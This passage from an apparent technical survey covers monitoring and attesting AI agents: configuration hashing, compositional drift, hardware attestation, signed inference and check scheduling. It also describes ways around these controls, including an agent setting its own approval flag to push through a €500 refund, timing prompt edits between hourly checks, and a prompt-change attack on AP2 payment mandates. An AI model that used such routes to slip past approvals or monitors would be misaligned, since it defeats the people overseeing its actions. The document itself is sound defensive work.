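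Even a complete record is useful only if its values are accurate. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their records of 13 open-source agents, such as a new tool, a removed approval step or a different model provider. Their comparison program found all 33 and classified each one correctly. But they had edited the records rather than the agents, so the program only had to compare two structured documents. The result doesn't show what would happen if someone changed an agent without updating its record, and they acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. The shop should therefore generate its record from the deployed parts, not from a form that a developer fills in.

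### KYA

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit, Know Your Agents, that uses this kind of hashing. The toolkit takes a list of fields that affect what an agent may do, writes them in RFC 8785's format and computes one SHA-256 hash. The fields include the system prompt, model, tools, forbidden tools, access level and whether a human must take part. Quadri counts 18 fields but lists 19, so an operator should check the code to see what the hash covers.

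When KYA checks an agent, it recomputes the hash. If the hash matches the approved one, KYA reports no drift. Otherwise, it uses the approved hash to look up the stored definition, compares that with the current definition field by field, and reports a *structural difference*, such as a change to `system_prompt` or `tools[3]`. This is more useful to a reviewer than a list of changed bytes. KYA then logs the difference and prompts an operator to review it.

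KYA never overwrites an old definition. Even a rollback creates a new version that copies the earlier one. Each version records when the change reportedly happened and when KYA stored it. A large gap between the two times could mean a slow pipeline, a wrong clock or a backdated entry.

Quadri also describes a past fault in KYA's log. The log converted dates to text before hashing them, so a date and a piece of text with the same characters had the same hash, and an attacker could have swapped one for the other unnoticed. KYA now stores the type of each such value along with its contents. The shop's record could have the same fault if it converted everything to text.

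Quadri says the hash can't detect a provider that serves a new model under the same name, a tool that returns different data, or a change to the documents an agent searches. In each case, the agent's definition stays the same. Some changes of this kind show up in KYA's other measurements. For example, KYA records whether a human took part in each run, so it can flag an agent that is supposed to work with human oversight but acts alone 90% of the time.

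Quadri works at Veldt Labs, which makes KYA. His evaluation covers storage systems, speed and attack detection, among other things, but not how often real agents' definitions drift or how much of that drift KYA finds.

### When approved changes combine

So far, drift has meant a difference between the running agent and the approved one. In *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure*, Campbell (2026) points out that an agent can also become dangerous through approved changes. If each reviewer looks at only one change, nobody may notice what the changes permit together. In June he proposed a model that checks for this in two stages.

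The first stage is the comparison described above. Campbell writes *B*(*t*) for the approved composition at time *t*, which he updates after every approved change, and *E*(*t*) for the running composition. The difference is

*D*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) △ *B*(*t*),

where △ means everything that is in one set but not in both. *D*(*t*) therefore contains any part that is running without approval, along with any approved part that isn't running.

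The second stage asks what the approved parts can do in combination. reach(*B*(*t*)) is the set of everything they make possible, including actions that need several parts. *P*(*t*) is the set of everything the organisation's policy allows. Campbell calls it *compositional drift* if every change was within the policy when somebody approved it, but

reach(*B*(*t*)) ⊄ *P*(*t*),

which means that at least one possible action lies outside the policy.

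Suppose the shop's policy is that a human supervisor must approve every refund above €200. When the agent goes live, the payment tool enforces this by asking for a one-time code that only supervisors can issue. The shop then approves two changes:

- In March, the order tool gets a function called `update_order`, which lets the agent correct any field in an order record. The reviewer sees no risk to payments, because nothing in the order record can trigger one.
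- In May, the payment tool begins to accept a `supervisor_approved` mark in the order record as an alternative to the code. The reviewer assumes that only supervisors can set the mark, as was the case before March.

| Changes in place | Can the agent set the mark? | Does the payment tool accept the mark? | Can the agent refund €500 alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No |
| `update_order` only | Yes | No | No |
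| New payment rule only | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can find this by starting with the agent's permissions and repeatedly applying rules until they add nothing new:

1. The agent may write any field in an order record.
2. `supervisor_approved` is such a field, so the agent can set it.
3. The payment tool pays more than €200 if the mark is set, so the agent can make it pay €500.
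4. No supervisor took part in these steps, so the refund violates the policy.

The first stage finds no changes here because the shop updated its record after each approval. The running composition matches the approved one, so *D*(*t*) is empty and all the hashes match. The shop could fix the problem by preventing `update_order` from writing that one field and then rerunning the second stage.

Other controls may block an action that the tools would permit. For example, the bank might reject any refund above €200 from the agent's account. Campbell writes *G*(*t*) for the controls in force and raises an alarm only if the forbidden action is still possible despite them:

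effective_reach(*B*(*t*); *G*(*t*)) ⊄ *P*(*t*).

The shop should look at blocked cases too, because somebody might later lift the bank's limit without knowing what it was preventing.

### How far Campbell's model has been shown to work

Campbell demonstrates the model with two invented cases. In the first, an agent that analyses one dataset gets permission to create temporary stores for it, then to read a second, sensitive dataset, and then to delegate work to a child agent. Together, these permissions let it build a permanent searchable copy of the sensitive data that the child agent can query. In the second case, the agent gets another summarising tool, a higher rate limit and a formatting tool. This also adds three parts to the composition, but the agent can't do anything the policy forbids, so there is no alarm.

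The cases show that the model can distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones if somebody has supplied the right rules. The first case also shows how much the result depends on those rules. Campbell places the violation at the third change, but unless something confines the stores to the first dataset, the agent could arguably have copied the sensitive data into a store after the second change, before it had a child agent.

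The paper has not been peer-reviewed and contains no experiment, and Campbell does not claim that his method is effective in deployment. He specifies a test that would compare it with existing tools, but the test has not been run.

The idea is much older, as Campbell says. Companies have long checked that no employee can both create a supplier and approve payments to it. If the shop ran such a check on the agent's complete permissions after every change, it would also find the €500 refund. Campbell adds a link to the history of approvals and makes the check's result a reason to authorise the agent again.

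The hardest part would probably be recording the connections. The program can find the refund only if the record shows that the payment tool reads a field that the order tool can write. A list of tools and versions doesn't contain this information, which is a good reason to record relations, as *AgentFlow* recommends. The shop can know the connections inside the payment company's server only if the company discloses them.

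### Parts that only work together

Approved changes can also combine into an agent that works badly, because components can depend on each other in ways that no one declared. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this *undeclared coupling*. The refund code's reliance on the word "APPROVE" was one example, and a search index can create another.

Suppose the refund agent searches the shop's policy documents before each decision. An embedding model has converted every passage into a list of numbers, and these lists form a search index. When a customer complains, the same model converts the complaint, and the index returns the passages with the most similar numbers. If a developer upgrades the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the agent will compare lists from two models that represent text differently. As long as the lists have the same length, this may not produce an error message, but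 the agent will get less relevant passages and may apply the wrong return period.

| Coupling | What goes wrong if one part changes | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Search index and embedding model | Searches return poor matches | Store the embedding model's digest or version with the index |
| Adapter and base model | Behaviour is undefined | Store the base model's digest with the adapter |
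| Prompt and model | The reply has a format the agent's code doesn't expect | Run test cases on the pair |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one exact base model. The shop can check the first two couplings by comparing identifiers, if it has recorded them. The third needs a behavioural test, because a digest can't show whether a prompt suits a model.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole system. Like a package lockfile, it would pin an exact version of every part, but it would also cover models, prompts and indexes, and record which of them belong together. A resolver could then block deployment of the new embedding model with the old index. The shop could also use the file to restore an earlier combination in full, which it can't reliably do from separate version histories.

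Cesarano and Monperrus's proposal is a research direction, not a finished tool. Hosted models are its hardest case because the shop has neither its own copy of the weights nor a registry whose past entries can't be changed. When the provider retires a snapshot, the shop may have to replace the model and the prompts, thresholds and filters tuned to it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which the provider commits to a version and supplies cryptographic evidence of what it serves.

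The record can also help explain a problem after it appears. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a system whose answers get worse over two weeks. During that time, its operators rebuilt the search index for a new embedding model, tightened a filter and edited the prompt. The usual measurements of speed and errors look normal. If the system didn't log which versions produced each answer, its operators may be unable to tell which change was responsible. The refund agent could write the combined digest of its composition into the log entry for every refund. The shop could then group wrong refunds by composition and see which change they followed, unless several changes went live at once.

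## Measuring the running system and proving the result to others

Software on the refund agent's own server computes the combined digest that the shop compares with its record. An intruder who controls that server can skip the computation and report the approved digest. A partner such as the payment company may want to accept refund requests only from the approved agent, but even when there is no intruder, it has only the shop's word that this agent sent them.

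*Remote attestation* addresses both problems. The server signs evidence of what software it has loaded, usually with a key held in hardware where the server's software can't read it, and someone elsewhere checks the evidence.

### Who proves what to whom

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as an informational document, so it defines roles and messages but no particular protocol.

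| Role | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server that runs the agent |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its signing key | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The shop, from its approval record |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against those values | An independent service |
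| Relying party | Uses the verdict to make a decision | The payment company |

One organisation can fill several of these roles, but that can weaken the result. If the shop also runs the verifier, for example, the payment company again has to trust the shop. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares an agent's own log to a logbook written by a flight crew, and hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder that an independent investigator opens.

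### From startup to a signed report

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or protected component with a signing key and a set of registers. Software can only *extend* a register with a new measurement, not write a value of its choice into it. The register returns to its starting value when the machine restarts.

When the server starts:

1. Code that is hard to change, for example in read-only memory, hashes the firmware and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM extends a register with it, and only then does the firmware start.
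2. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, the bootloader for the operating system kernel, and the kernel for the agent's image. Each program also adds its measurement to a log.

When somebody later asks for evidence:

3. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The TPM signs the nonce and the current register values. This signed report is called a quote, and the server sends it back with the log.
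5. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate for the signing key, the signature and the nonce. It recomputes the register values from the log, and compares every logged measurement with the approved one.
6. It sends its verdict to the payment company, which decides whether to accept the refund request.

The nonce prevents the server from replaying an old quote, so it has to come from outside the server. According to the IETF draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), the relying party can also create it. The payment company could do this if it didn't want to depend on the verifier for freshness.

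The extension formula is

*R*ₙ = H(*R*ₙ₋₁ ∥ *m*ₙ),

where *R* is the register, *m*ₙ is the hash of the *n*th component, H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ∥ means "followed by". IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022) calls this a folding hash function, because one register of fixed length can cover any number of components.

A reader can work through a chain by hand using a toy rule in place of H. The rule multiplies the old register value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 00.

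| Component | Measurement | Register | Register if the bootloader measures 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Bootloader | 58 | 75 | 76 |
| Kernel | 12 | 37 | 44 |
| Agent image | 47 | 06 | 55 |

The altered bootloader changes every later value. A different order would also change the result. If the agent image came before the kernel, the register would end at 16. With the toy rule, an intruder could restore the expected value by extending the register once more with 21, since 7 × 55 + 21 = 406. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

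Each component is measured before it runs, so a malicious bootloader can't remove its own measurement. Birkholz and colleagues note that a TPM relies on other components to send it measurements, so the bootloader could still send a false measurement of the kernel. But the verifier would detect the malicious bootloader from its measurement and should distrust every log entry after it.

The log also helps with ordinary maintenance. After a kernel update, for example, the verifier can see that only the kernel changed and check whether the new measurement belongs to a release the shop has approved.

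### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

If the shop rents its server from a cloud company, that company controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. The hypervisor can normally read and change the virtual machines' memory, and it may also supply their TPMs in software. Trusting the quote then requires trusting the cloud company.

In a *confidential virtual machine*, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. It also measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs a report of them. The shop no longer has to trust the cloud company's software, but it does have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

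This protection doesn't extend to a GPU. If the shop runs an open-weight model, the weights and the customers' messages pass through GPU memory, where the hypervisor could access them. A *confidential GPU* protects its own memory, signs a report of its identity and firmware, and exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine.

### Omega's layered attestation

Omega, which Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, published in December, combines both kinds of hardware and measures the agent on top of them. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because starting a separate one for each agent took about 18 seconds. A small monitor has the highest privilege, the platform that manages the agents has less, and the agents and the model have the least. The attestation works in layers:

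1. An AMD processor measures the monitor before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor measures the firmware, and the firmware measures the platform. Startup continues only if both match expected values stored in the monitor.
3. The platform checks the GPU's signed report.
4. A user sends a nonce. The processor signs a report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a newly made public key. The user then sets up an encrypted connection with that key, so later requests can't end up at a different, unmeasured machine.
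5. When somebody first uses an agent, Omega measures its code, its policy, its model and any LoRA adapters, and stores the results.
6. After each task, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and returns them in a report together with the stored measurements.

Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because each report requires new measurements only for the new parts. They averaged the delays over 100 runs.

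| What Omega attests | Delay | When the delay occurs, if Omega reuses earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Once per user |
| Model | 15.6 s | When Omega first loads the model |
| Agent | 1.6 s | When Omega first loads the agent |
| Input and output | About 0.2 s | At every request |

If these steps ran one after another, the first request would wait about 25.7 seconds. Over 100 requests, the average wait would be (25.5 + 100 × 0.2)/100, or roughly 0.46 seconds, which is tolerable for refunds. A larger model would lengthen the initial delay because it has more bytes to hash.

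Protected hardware also slows the agent's normal work. Each turn took 36% longer on average than in ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU, and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines. A turn took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. These figures exclude measurement time.

The prototype that produced these figures lacked the hardware separation between privilege levels, and the tests ran without the measured startup in steps 1 and 2. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate test that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time per task. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the complete design.

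They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that a valid report can only come from a genuine Omega instance that computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works and that Omega has a secure connection to the registry that stores the agents and models. It covers the protocol but not the code that implements it.

Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as one of Omega's defences, protecting against backdoored models. Attestation can detect that the approved model has been replaced with a backdoored one, but not that the approved model itself contains a backdoor.

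### Binding a refund to the state of the machine

A quote shows what the server had loaded, and the agent's log shows what the agent did. Sokolov wants to join the two so that nobody can attach a false log entry to a genuine quote. His log entries record an action, who authorised it and its outcome. The server hashes the outcome and combines the hash with the verifier's nonce, and the TPM includes the result in the data it signs. A model measurement goes into one of the TPM's registers.

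For the refund agent, the outcome might be "€180 refunded for order 5521". If someone later changed the amount to €18, its hash would no longer match the quote.

Sokolov tested the idea in four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model measurement | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected |

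In the "contested" case, the log can appear correct and include a valid authorisation for the refund, even though the hardware evidence shows that the server had loaded a different model from the one the shop claims.

The test used a TPM emulated in software, an invented log entry and a minimal verifier. The model measurement was a made-up digest, not the hash of a real model file. The four results therefore show only that the messages fit together as intended. Sokolov acknowledges this and names a test with a real TPM and a measured model as the next step.

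Even with a real TPM, the signature would not prove that the model produced the outcome. A TPM signs whatever extra data an authorised program gives it, so the payment company would have to trust that the measured software passes on only genuine outcomes. The company couldn't check by repeating the request, because the model may answer differently the second time.

### Checks inside the agent's own process

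Other designs don't need special hardware. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, describe a checkpoint for agents that work across organisations. Before the agent's model runs, ATI compares the model with the approved one, checks the module and function name of a selected tool, and compares a hash of the system prompt with the approved hash. Separate checks cover the caller's identity, certificate and permissions.

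They tested ATI in a simulation of university offices. They ran each attack in five wordings on five models, three times per combination, and a panel of language models judged whether ATI or the agent itself had stopped the attack.

| What the attacker replaced | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% | 100% |
| Tool | 81% | 100% |
| System prompt | 27% | 100% |

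The figure for model replacement is zero because the substitute model performed its task and showed no suspicious behaviour for anything else to detect. In the other two attacks, the agents often refused the bad instructions without help, though how often depended heavily on the model.

The 100% figures show only that the check was in the right place in the code, since the program compared values that the experimenters had just changed with values it had stored. The tool check also seems weak, because editing a function in place leaves its module and function name unchanged. A hash of the tool's code would be better.

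Enabling every check raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% across all 14 attacks, but Nguyen and Husain inferred some of those values from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Checking a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, nearly all of it for signatures and the log. The model and tool comparison took 0.2 microseconds, excluding the prompt hash.

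Nguyen and Husain have also released a package in which the calling agent's host signs a report of the current model, tools and prompt, and the receiving organisation compares it with the approved values. The payment company could use this to check each refund request. The test results come from the simulation, not from this package. ATI can catch a colleague who changes the prompt without approval, but it can't catch an attacker who has taken over the host, because the host writes the report itself and the attacker can make it sign one with the approved values.

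### System-call evidence every second

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that measures what an agent does rather than what it consists of. AEGIS is for agents on high-performance computers, where many users share storage and machines. To open a file, connect to a network address or start another program, a program must make a request to the operating system's kernel, called a system call. AEGIS records six kinds of system calls with small probes in the kernel.

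In AEGIS, a collector on each machine signs a summary of the agent's calls every second and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the summary with a profile of what the agent's task permits, such as certain folders, addresses and data volumes. It also compares agents with each other to detect when one writes a file that another reads and sends elsewhere. Depending on how severe the violation is, AEGIS can slow down, suspend or terminate the agent's job.

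On a real machine, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay is half the interval between checks because the attacks began halfway through it.

| Interval between reports | Median delay | Processor time used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 50 ms | 0.44% |
| 1 s | 500 ms | 0.04% |
| 10 s | 5 s | 0.004% |

The probes add more overhead than the verifier. In stress tests that only repeated one kind of call, opening files took 24% longer, reading 28.3% longer and connecting 4% longer. The slowdown would be much smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model.

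AEGIS raised no alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions. With so few actions, the true rate of false alarms could still be around 7% per action. In a separate controlled test, detecting one of the four attacks depended on an optional list of known malicious phrases.

Detection within half a second can still be too late. The attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them, which is enough for a password or a cloud access key. AEGIS can limit a large theft of data, but the operator should still replace the agent's credentials after any alarm.

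For the refund agent, this kind of evidence would reveal a compromised package that reads credential files or contacts an unknown address, but not a changed prompt that makes the agent approve bad refunds. With the changed prompt, the agent would still open the same files and contact the same servers.

### What an outsider has to trust

| Design | What it measures | What the tests used | What an outsider has to trust |
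|---|---|---|---|
| Omega (Bodea and colleagues) | Platform, agent code, model, adapters, policy, input and output | Real confidential hardware, without the full isolation and measured startup | AMD, Nvidia and Omega's code |
| Sokolov's composition | Startup state, model and the outcome of an action | An emulated TPM | The TPM's maker, the verifier and the measured software |
| ATI (Nguyen and Husain) | Model, tools and prompt | A simulation in one process | The organisation that runs the agent, and its host |
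| AEGIS (Li and colleagues) | File, network and program activity | One real machine, plus controlled tests | The cluster's operator, kernel and collectors |

A shop that mainly fears mistakes by its own staff could start with checks like ATI's, which add almost no overhead. These checks would give the payment company little beyond what a contract provides. Only the two hardware designs offer much to an outsider who doesn't want to rely on the shop, and neither has been tested as a whole. Parts of the approach are already in use. Sokolov names Keylime, an open-source system that repeatedly checks TPM quotes from whole machines against approved values.

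In every design, the outsider also has to trust that the approved values describe a safe agent.

### Changes that the measurements miss

**Memory after loading.** A fresh nonce shows that a quote was signed recently, but the measurements in it may be old. Suppose the server measures the agent's image on Monday, and on Wednesday an attacker exploits a bug in the running agent and alters its code in memory. A quote requested on Thursday will have a new nonce but still contain Monday's measurements, so it will pass verification. Bodea and colleagues explicitly assume that a component keeps behaving as measured, and don't defend against later compromise. System-call evidence can reveal some of these attacks, but only if the altered agent does something its profile forbids and the kernel is still intact.

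**Interpreted files.** Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash files as the system uses them and extend a TPM register with the hashes. If its policy covers only programs and compiled libraries, IMA will miss the agent's Python files, just as a monitor for new executables does. Somebody could then rewrite the refund logic without changing any measurement. The shop can add these files to the policy, or measure the whole image and make it read-only. Neither method covers code that the agent runs without saving it to a file.

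**Remote tools and models.** The payment company's tool server and the hosted model run on other machines, so the shop's TPM can't measure them. Omega has the same limit. Bodea and colleagues list attestation of tool servers among its defences, but the protocol they describe measures only the components Omega itself loads.

The RATS architecture allows for systems with several parts. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it and passes it on. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router in which one module reports for all the others. The refund agent's server could be the lead attester if the payment company and the model provider supplied evidence about their machines. The shop would need both companies to cooperate, whereas a router's owner controls every module.

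**Physical attacks.** Hardware evidence can't be trusted if somebody can extract the signing key or make the processor sign a false report. BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, used a memory module that reported a false size to defeat the attestation of AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD responded with a firmware update. In October 2025, TEE.fail used a device placed between a processor and its memory to recover attestation keys from Intel server processors, which made it possible to forge reports. Manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent, and Bodea and colleagues exclude them too.

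Such attacks matter little if the shop is worried about an intruder on the internet, who can't touch the server. They matter more if the shop wants proof from a company about that company's own machines, because a model provider that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the hardware meant to expose it. The evidence is therefore weaker than the phrase "hardware-rooted" suggests, though few providers would go that far to save on computing costs.

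### Signing each inference

Earlier sections left the hosted model as a name that the provider reports and a set of replies that the shop can test. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that the provider sign every reply. The signature would cover:

- a hash of the reply and, optionally, of the request
- the model's name and version, and a digest of its weights
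- an identifier for the deployment, meaning the particular installation of the model
- the time, a nonce and a sequence number.

The customer would download the provider's public key, check the signature, and reject replies that are too old or repeat an earlier nonce. A separate signed record would link the key to one deployment and its weights. Further records would lead back to the training data.

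This would prevent a gateway from altering a reply unnoticed. The shop could store the digest of the weights at approval and see on the next request whether `support-model-latest` had moved to other weights, even though it can't inspect the weights themselves. In a dispute, the provider could not deny having sent a reply. The hash of the request should not be optional, because without it somebody in the middle could swap two fresh replies, and a customer with an invalid complaint might get the approval meant for another.

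A dishonest provider that held the signing key could still serve a cheaper model and sign the expensive model's digest.

To close this gap, the provider could create the signing key inside confidential hardware and put a hash of the public key in the hardware's report, much as Omega does for its encrypted connection. If only the measured inference software could use the key, a signature would show that this software had produced the reply. Sharif's format has a field for a hardware report, but his steps for verifying the full chain don't include checking it. Customers would also need somebody to inspect the inference software and publish its approved measurement, and providers that keep their code secret may not welcome this.

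The digest would also leave out much of what determines a reply. Sharif's signed fields don't include hidden prompts, safety classifiers or inference software. The compiler bug at Anthropic in 2025 and the altered prompts at xAI would have left the weights, and therefore their digest, unchanged.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which the IETF describes as work in progress, and its March 2026 version had an expiry date of 2 October. It doesn't specify a canonical form for the signed data, so two correct programs could disagree about whether a signature is valid. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) mentions another unfinished format, TRACE, which ties the model's identity to a measurement of the running system and a hash of its tool calls.

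Sharif says that no production system signs inferences in this way, although he doesn't report a survey of providers. No signature ties the model names that Anthropic and OpenAI report, or OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, to particular weights. If the shop wants signed evidence about a closed model, it will probably have to negotiate for it.

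## When to check again, and what to do when the check fails

A digest comparison or a model test covers only the moment when it runs, but the refund agent pays refunds all day. The shop therefore has to decide when to repeat each check and what the agent may do if a check fails or returns no result.

### Four times to check

| When the shop checks | Drift it can miss | Delay | If the checker is down |
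|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent starts | Anything that changes afterwards | Slower starts | New copies can't start, running ones carry on |
| When something reports a change | Changes that nobody reports | None for customers | Reports may get lost |
| At fixed intervals | Changes that revert between checks | None for customers | The last result gets older |
| Before each refund | Changes between the check and the payment, and changes that reverted before it | Every refund waits | Refunds stop, or go out unchecked |

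Checks triggered by change events work well for the shop's own systems. Its image registry and configuration store can send a message whenever somebody moves a tag or edits a prompt, and the check can run seconds later. But the shop gets no message when a model provider swaps its inference software or an intruder edits a file on the server, so it needs interval checks as well.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

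Suppose a check runs every *T* minutes and examines only the state at that moment. If a change starts at a random time, lasts *d* minutes and then reverts, the check misses it with probability

1 − *d*/*T*, or zero if *d* is at least *T*.

An hourly check misses half of all changes that last 30 minutes. If a change persists, the next check finds it within 60 minutes, and after 30 minutes on average.

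| Interval | Misses a 5-minute change | Misses a 30-minute change | Average wait to find a persistent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 0% | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 98% | 12 hours |

If the agent pays 40 refunds an hour and is checked hourly, it will pay 20 on average between a persistent change and the check that detects it. The table also assumes that a check detects any change present when it runs, which is reasonable for a digest but too optimistic for a model test.

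An attacker who knows that the check runs on the hour can edit the prompt at 10:01 and restore it at 10:59, and the check will never find the change. The shop can prevent this by checking at a random moment within each hour. The average time to detect a persistent change rises only from 30 to 35 minutes, and a 30-minute change escapes detection at most 56% of the time, however the attacker times it. This works only if she can't see when the checks run.

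The shop can check a part's history as well as its present state. If the configuration store keeps every edit, an hourly check of the edit history would find the 10:01 change even if somebody had reversed it before the check. Hosted models have no such history that a customer can read.

### Checking before a refund

A check just before the payment can miss an earlier change that affected the model's decision. Suppose somebody alters the prompt at 10:00, the model decides to pay a refund at 10:01, and the prompt returns to normal at 10:02. A check at 10:03 will pass, and the shop will pay a refund that the altered prompt produced. To prevent this, the agent should compute the digests from the prompt and tool definitions it sends to the model, and attach those digests to the refund request.

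Some checks are too slow to run for every refund. Hashing a prompt takes well under a millisecond, but testing the order tool or the model can take dozens of requests. For the slow checks, the shop can set a maximum age for the last passing result. It might pay a refund only if the prompt and tool definitions match for this request, somebody measured the server within the past hour, and the model passed its test within the past day. The exposure window then differs by component, but the shop knows how long each window is.

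Even a fast decision has overhead. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built, the agent must ask a separate service for permission before each action, which adds a network round trip, a policy evaluation and a write to permanent storage. If the service also signs each log entry and links it to the previous one before answering, requests queue up. The service can answer sooner by storing the entry first and signing it shortly afterwards, but until the entry is signed, somebody could alter it without being detected. Oswal and Cadeddu regard this choice as a matter of security as well as speed.

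They also say their design isn't worthwhile for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation and never has to convince an outsider of what it did. For such an agent, checks inside its own process are simpler and sufficient. The refund agent has few actions, but it asks another company to move money, so a separate checkpoint is easier to justify.

### Credentials that depend on a check

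The shop can enforce a check by withholding the agent's credentials until the check passes. The identity system SPIRE, which implements a set of specifications called SPIFFE, can do this. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, issuing an identity works roughly like this:

1. The shop registers an identity for the refund agent, along with properties that a program must have to receive it.
2. A SPIRE program on each node proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with an identity document from the cloud company.
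3. When the refund agent asks for a credential, the program on the node gets its process number from the operating system and looks up further properties, such as the Pod's account in Kubernetes.
4. If these match the registered properties, the agent receives a short-lived certificate.

*SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) gives an example in which the required properties include the container image's ID. This is stricter than accepting any signed image, because a signed build that nobody approved has a different ID. Teleport's *Sigstore Workload Attestation* describes a commercial alternative that looks up the signatures for the running image's digest when a program requests a credential.

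The payment company can then refuse any request without a valid certificate. According to Vega, certificates last one hour by default, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. However, SPIFFE and SPIRE only authenticate a program, and other software has to decide whether that program may pay €500.

By default, SPIRE renews a certificate halfway through its life, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, so a one-hour certificate always has between 30 and 60 minutes left. This lets the refund agent keep working for that long if SPIRE's server fails, but it also lets a drifted agent keep working for that long after the shop stops issuing certificates because of a failed check.

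| Certificate lifetime | Renewal | How long the last certificate works after issuing stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (default) | After 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 36 hours | After 12 hours | 24 to 36 hours |

The second row shows the shortest certificate that works with SPIRE's setting for surviving long outages. The setting reserves at least 24 hours of remaining life and requires at least 12 more before renewal, so the certificate must last at least 36 hours. This helps during an outage, but it also lets an altered agent hold valid credentials for a long time.

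A short certificate lifetime also doesn't prove that anyone measured the agent recently. Vega lists continuous verification as a goal, but SPIRE has examined programs when they first connect. SPIFFE lets the agent receive renewed certificates over that same open connection, so a renewal may involve no new examination. Examining the agent again would help little against an intruder who edits a file in the running container, because the image ID stays the same. The shop would need to tie each certificate to a real measurement of the agent and have the agent reconnect for each one.

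The properties SPIRE usually checks also leave out the prompt, the tool definitions and the model. Red Hat reports that SPIRE's developers are exploring a way to chain several checks, so that one identity could require the right part of the cluster, a signed image and a validated agent card. Until something like that exists, the shop can run its own check before the agent gets the payment credential.

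### A payment protocol that signs the purchase but not the agent

The certificate identifies the refund agent, but it doesn't record which composition made a particular refund. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 for shopping agents, has a similar gap. AP2 uses signed statements called mandates, one to authorise a purchase and another to authorise its payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, so verification fails if someone reuses them for a different shopping cart.

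If the user won't be present for a transaction, she signs broader mandates beforehand that set limits and name the agent's public key. The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key. A merchant can verify that the named key signed them and that they fall within the user's limits. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that version 0.2 of the protocol doesn't reliably bind the origin and integrity of the software and model to the transaction. Someone could replace the model or change a prompt while the agent keeps its key, and every signature would still be valid.

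One of their demonstrations starts with a prompt change. A user asks a shopping system for a camera that costs no more than $50. A second agent in the system should raise a warning if the proposed mandate exceeds that limit, but a new release has changed that agent's prompt so that it accepts plausible explanations. A malicious merchant then claims that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no named payee. The shopping agent writes these terms into the mandate. The user sees no warning and approves them, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

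The attack needs all three steps, so the prompt change alone does no harm. Aviv and colleagues recommend treating prompts as versioned releases and having the shopping agent reject any prompt that isn't part of an approved release. They also suggest moving the warning rule out of the model into ordinary code, and having the approval screen reject a maximum above the user's limit. The last measure seems the most dependable because it would work even if somebody had approved the bad prompt.

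The researchers tested the attacks on a system they built because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. The tests show that the protocol allows these attacks, but not how often they happen or whether banks would stop the payments. More generally, the researchers recommend binding the relevant context to what the agent signs, or refusing transactions that lack this binding.

For the refund agent, the binding could be an authorisation record with these fields:

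- the order, the amount and the recipient
- the combined digest of the composition that made the decision
- the time and result of the latest check of each part
- the version of the refund policy that applied
- a number that the payment company chose for this request, to prevent reuse.

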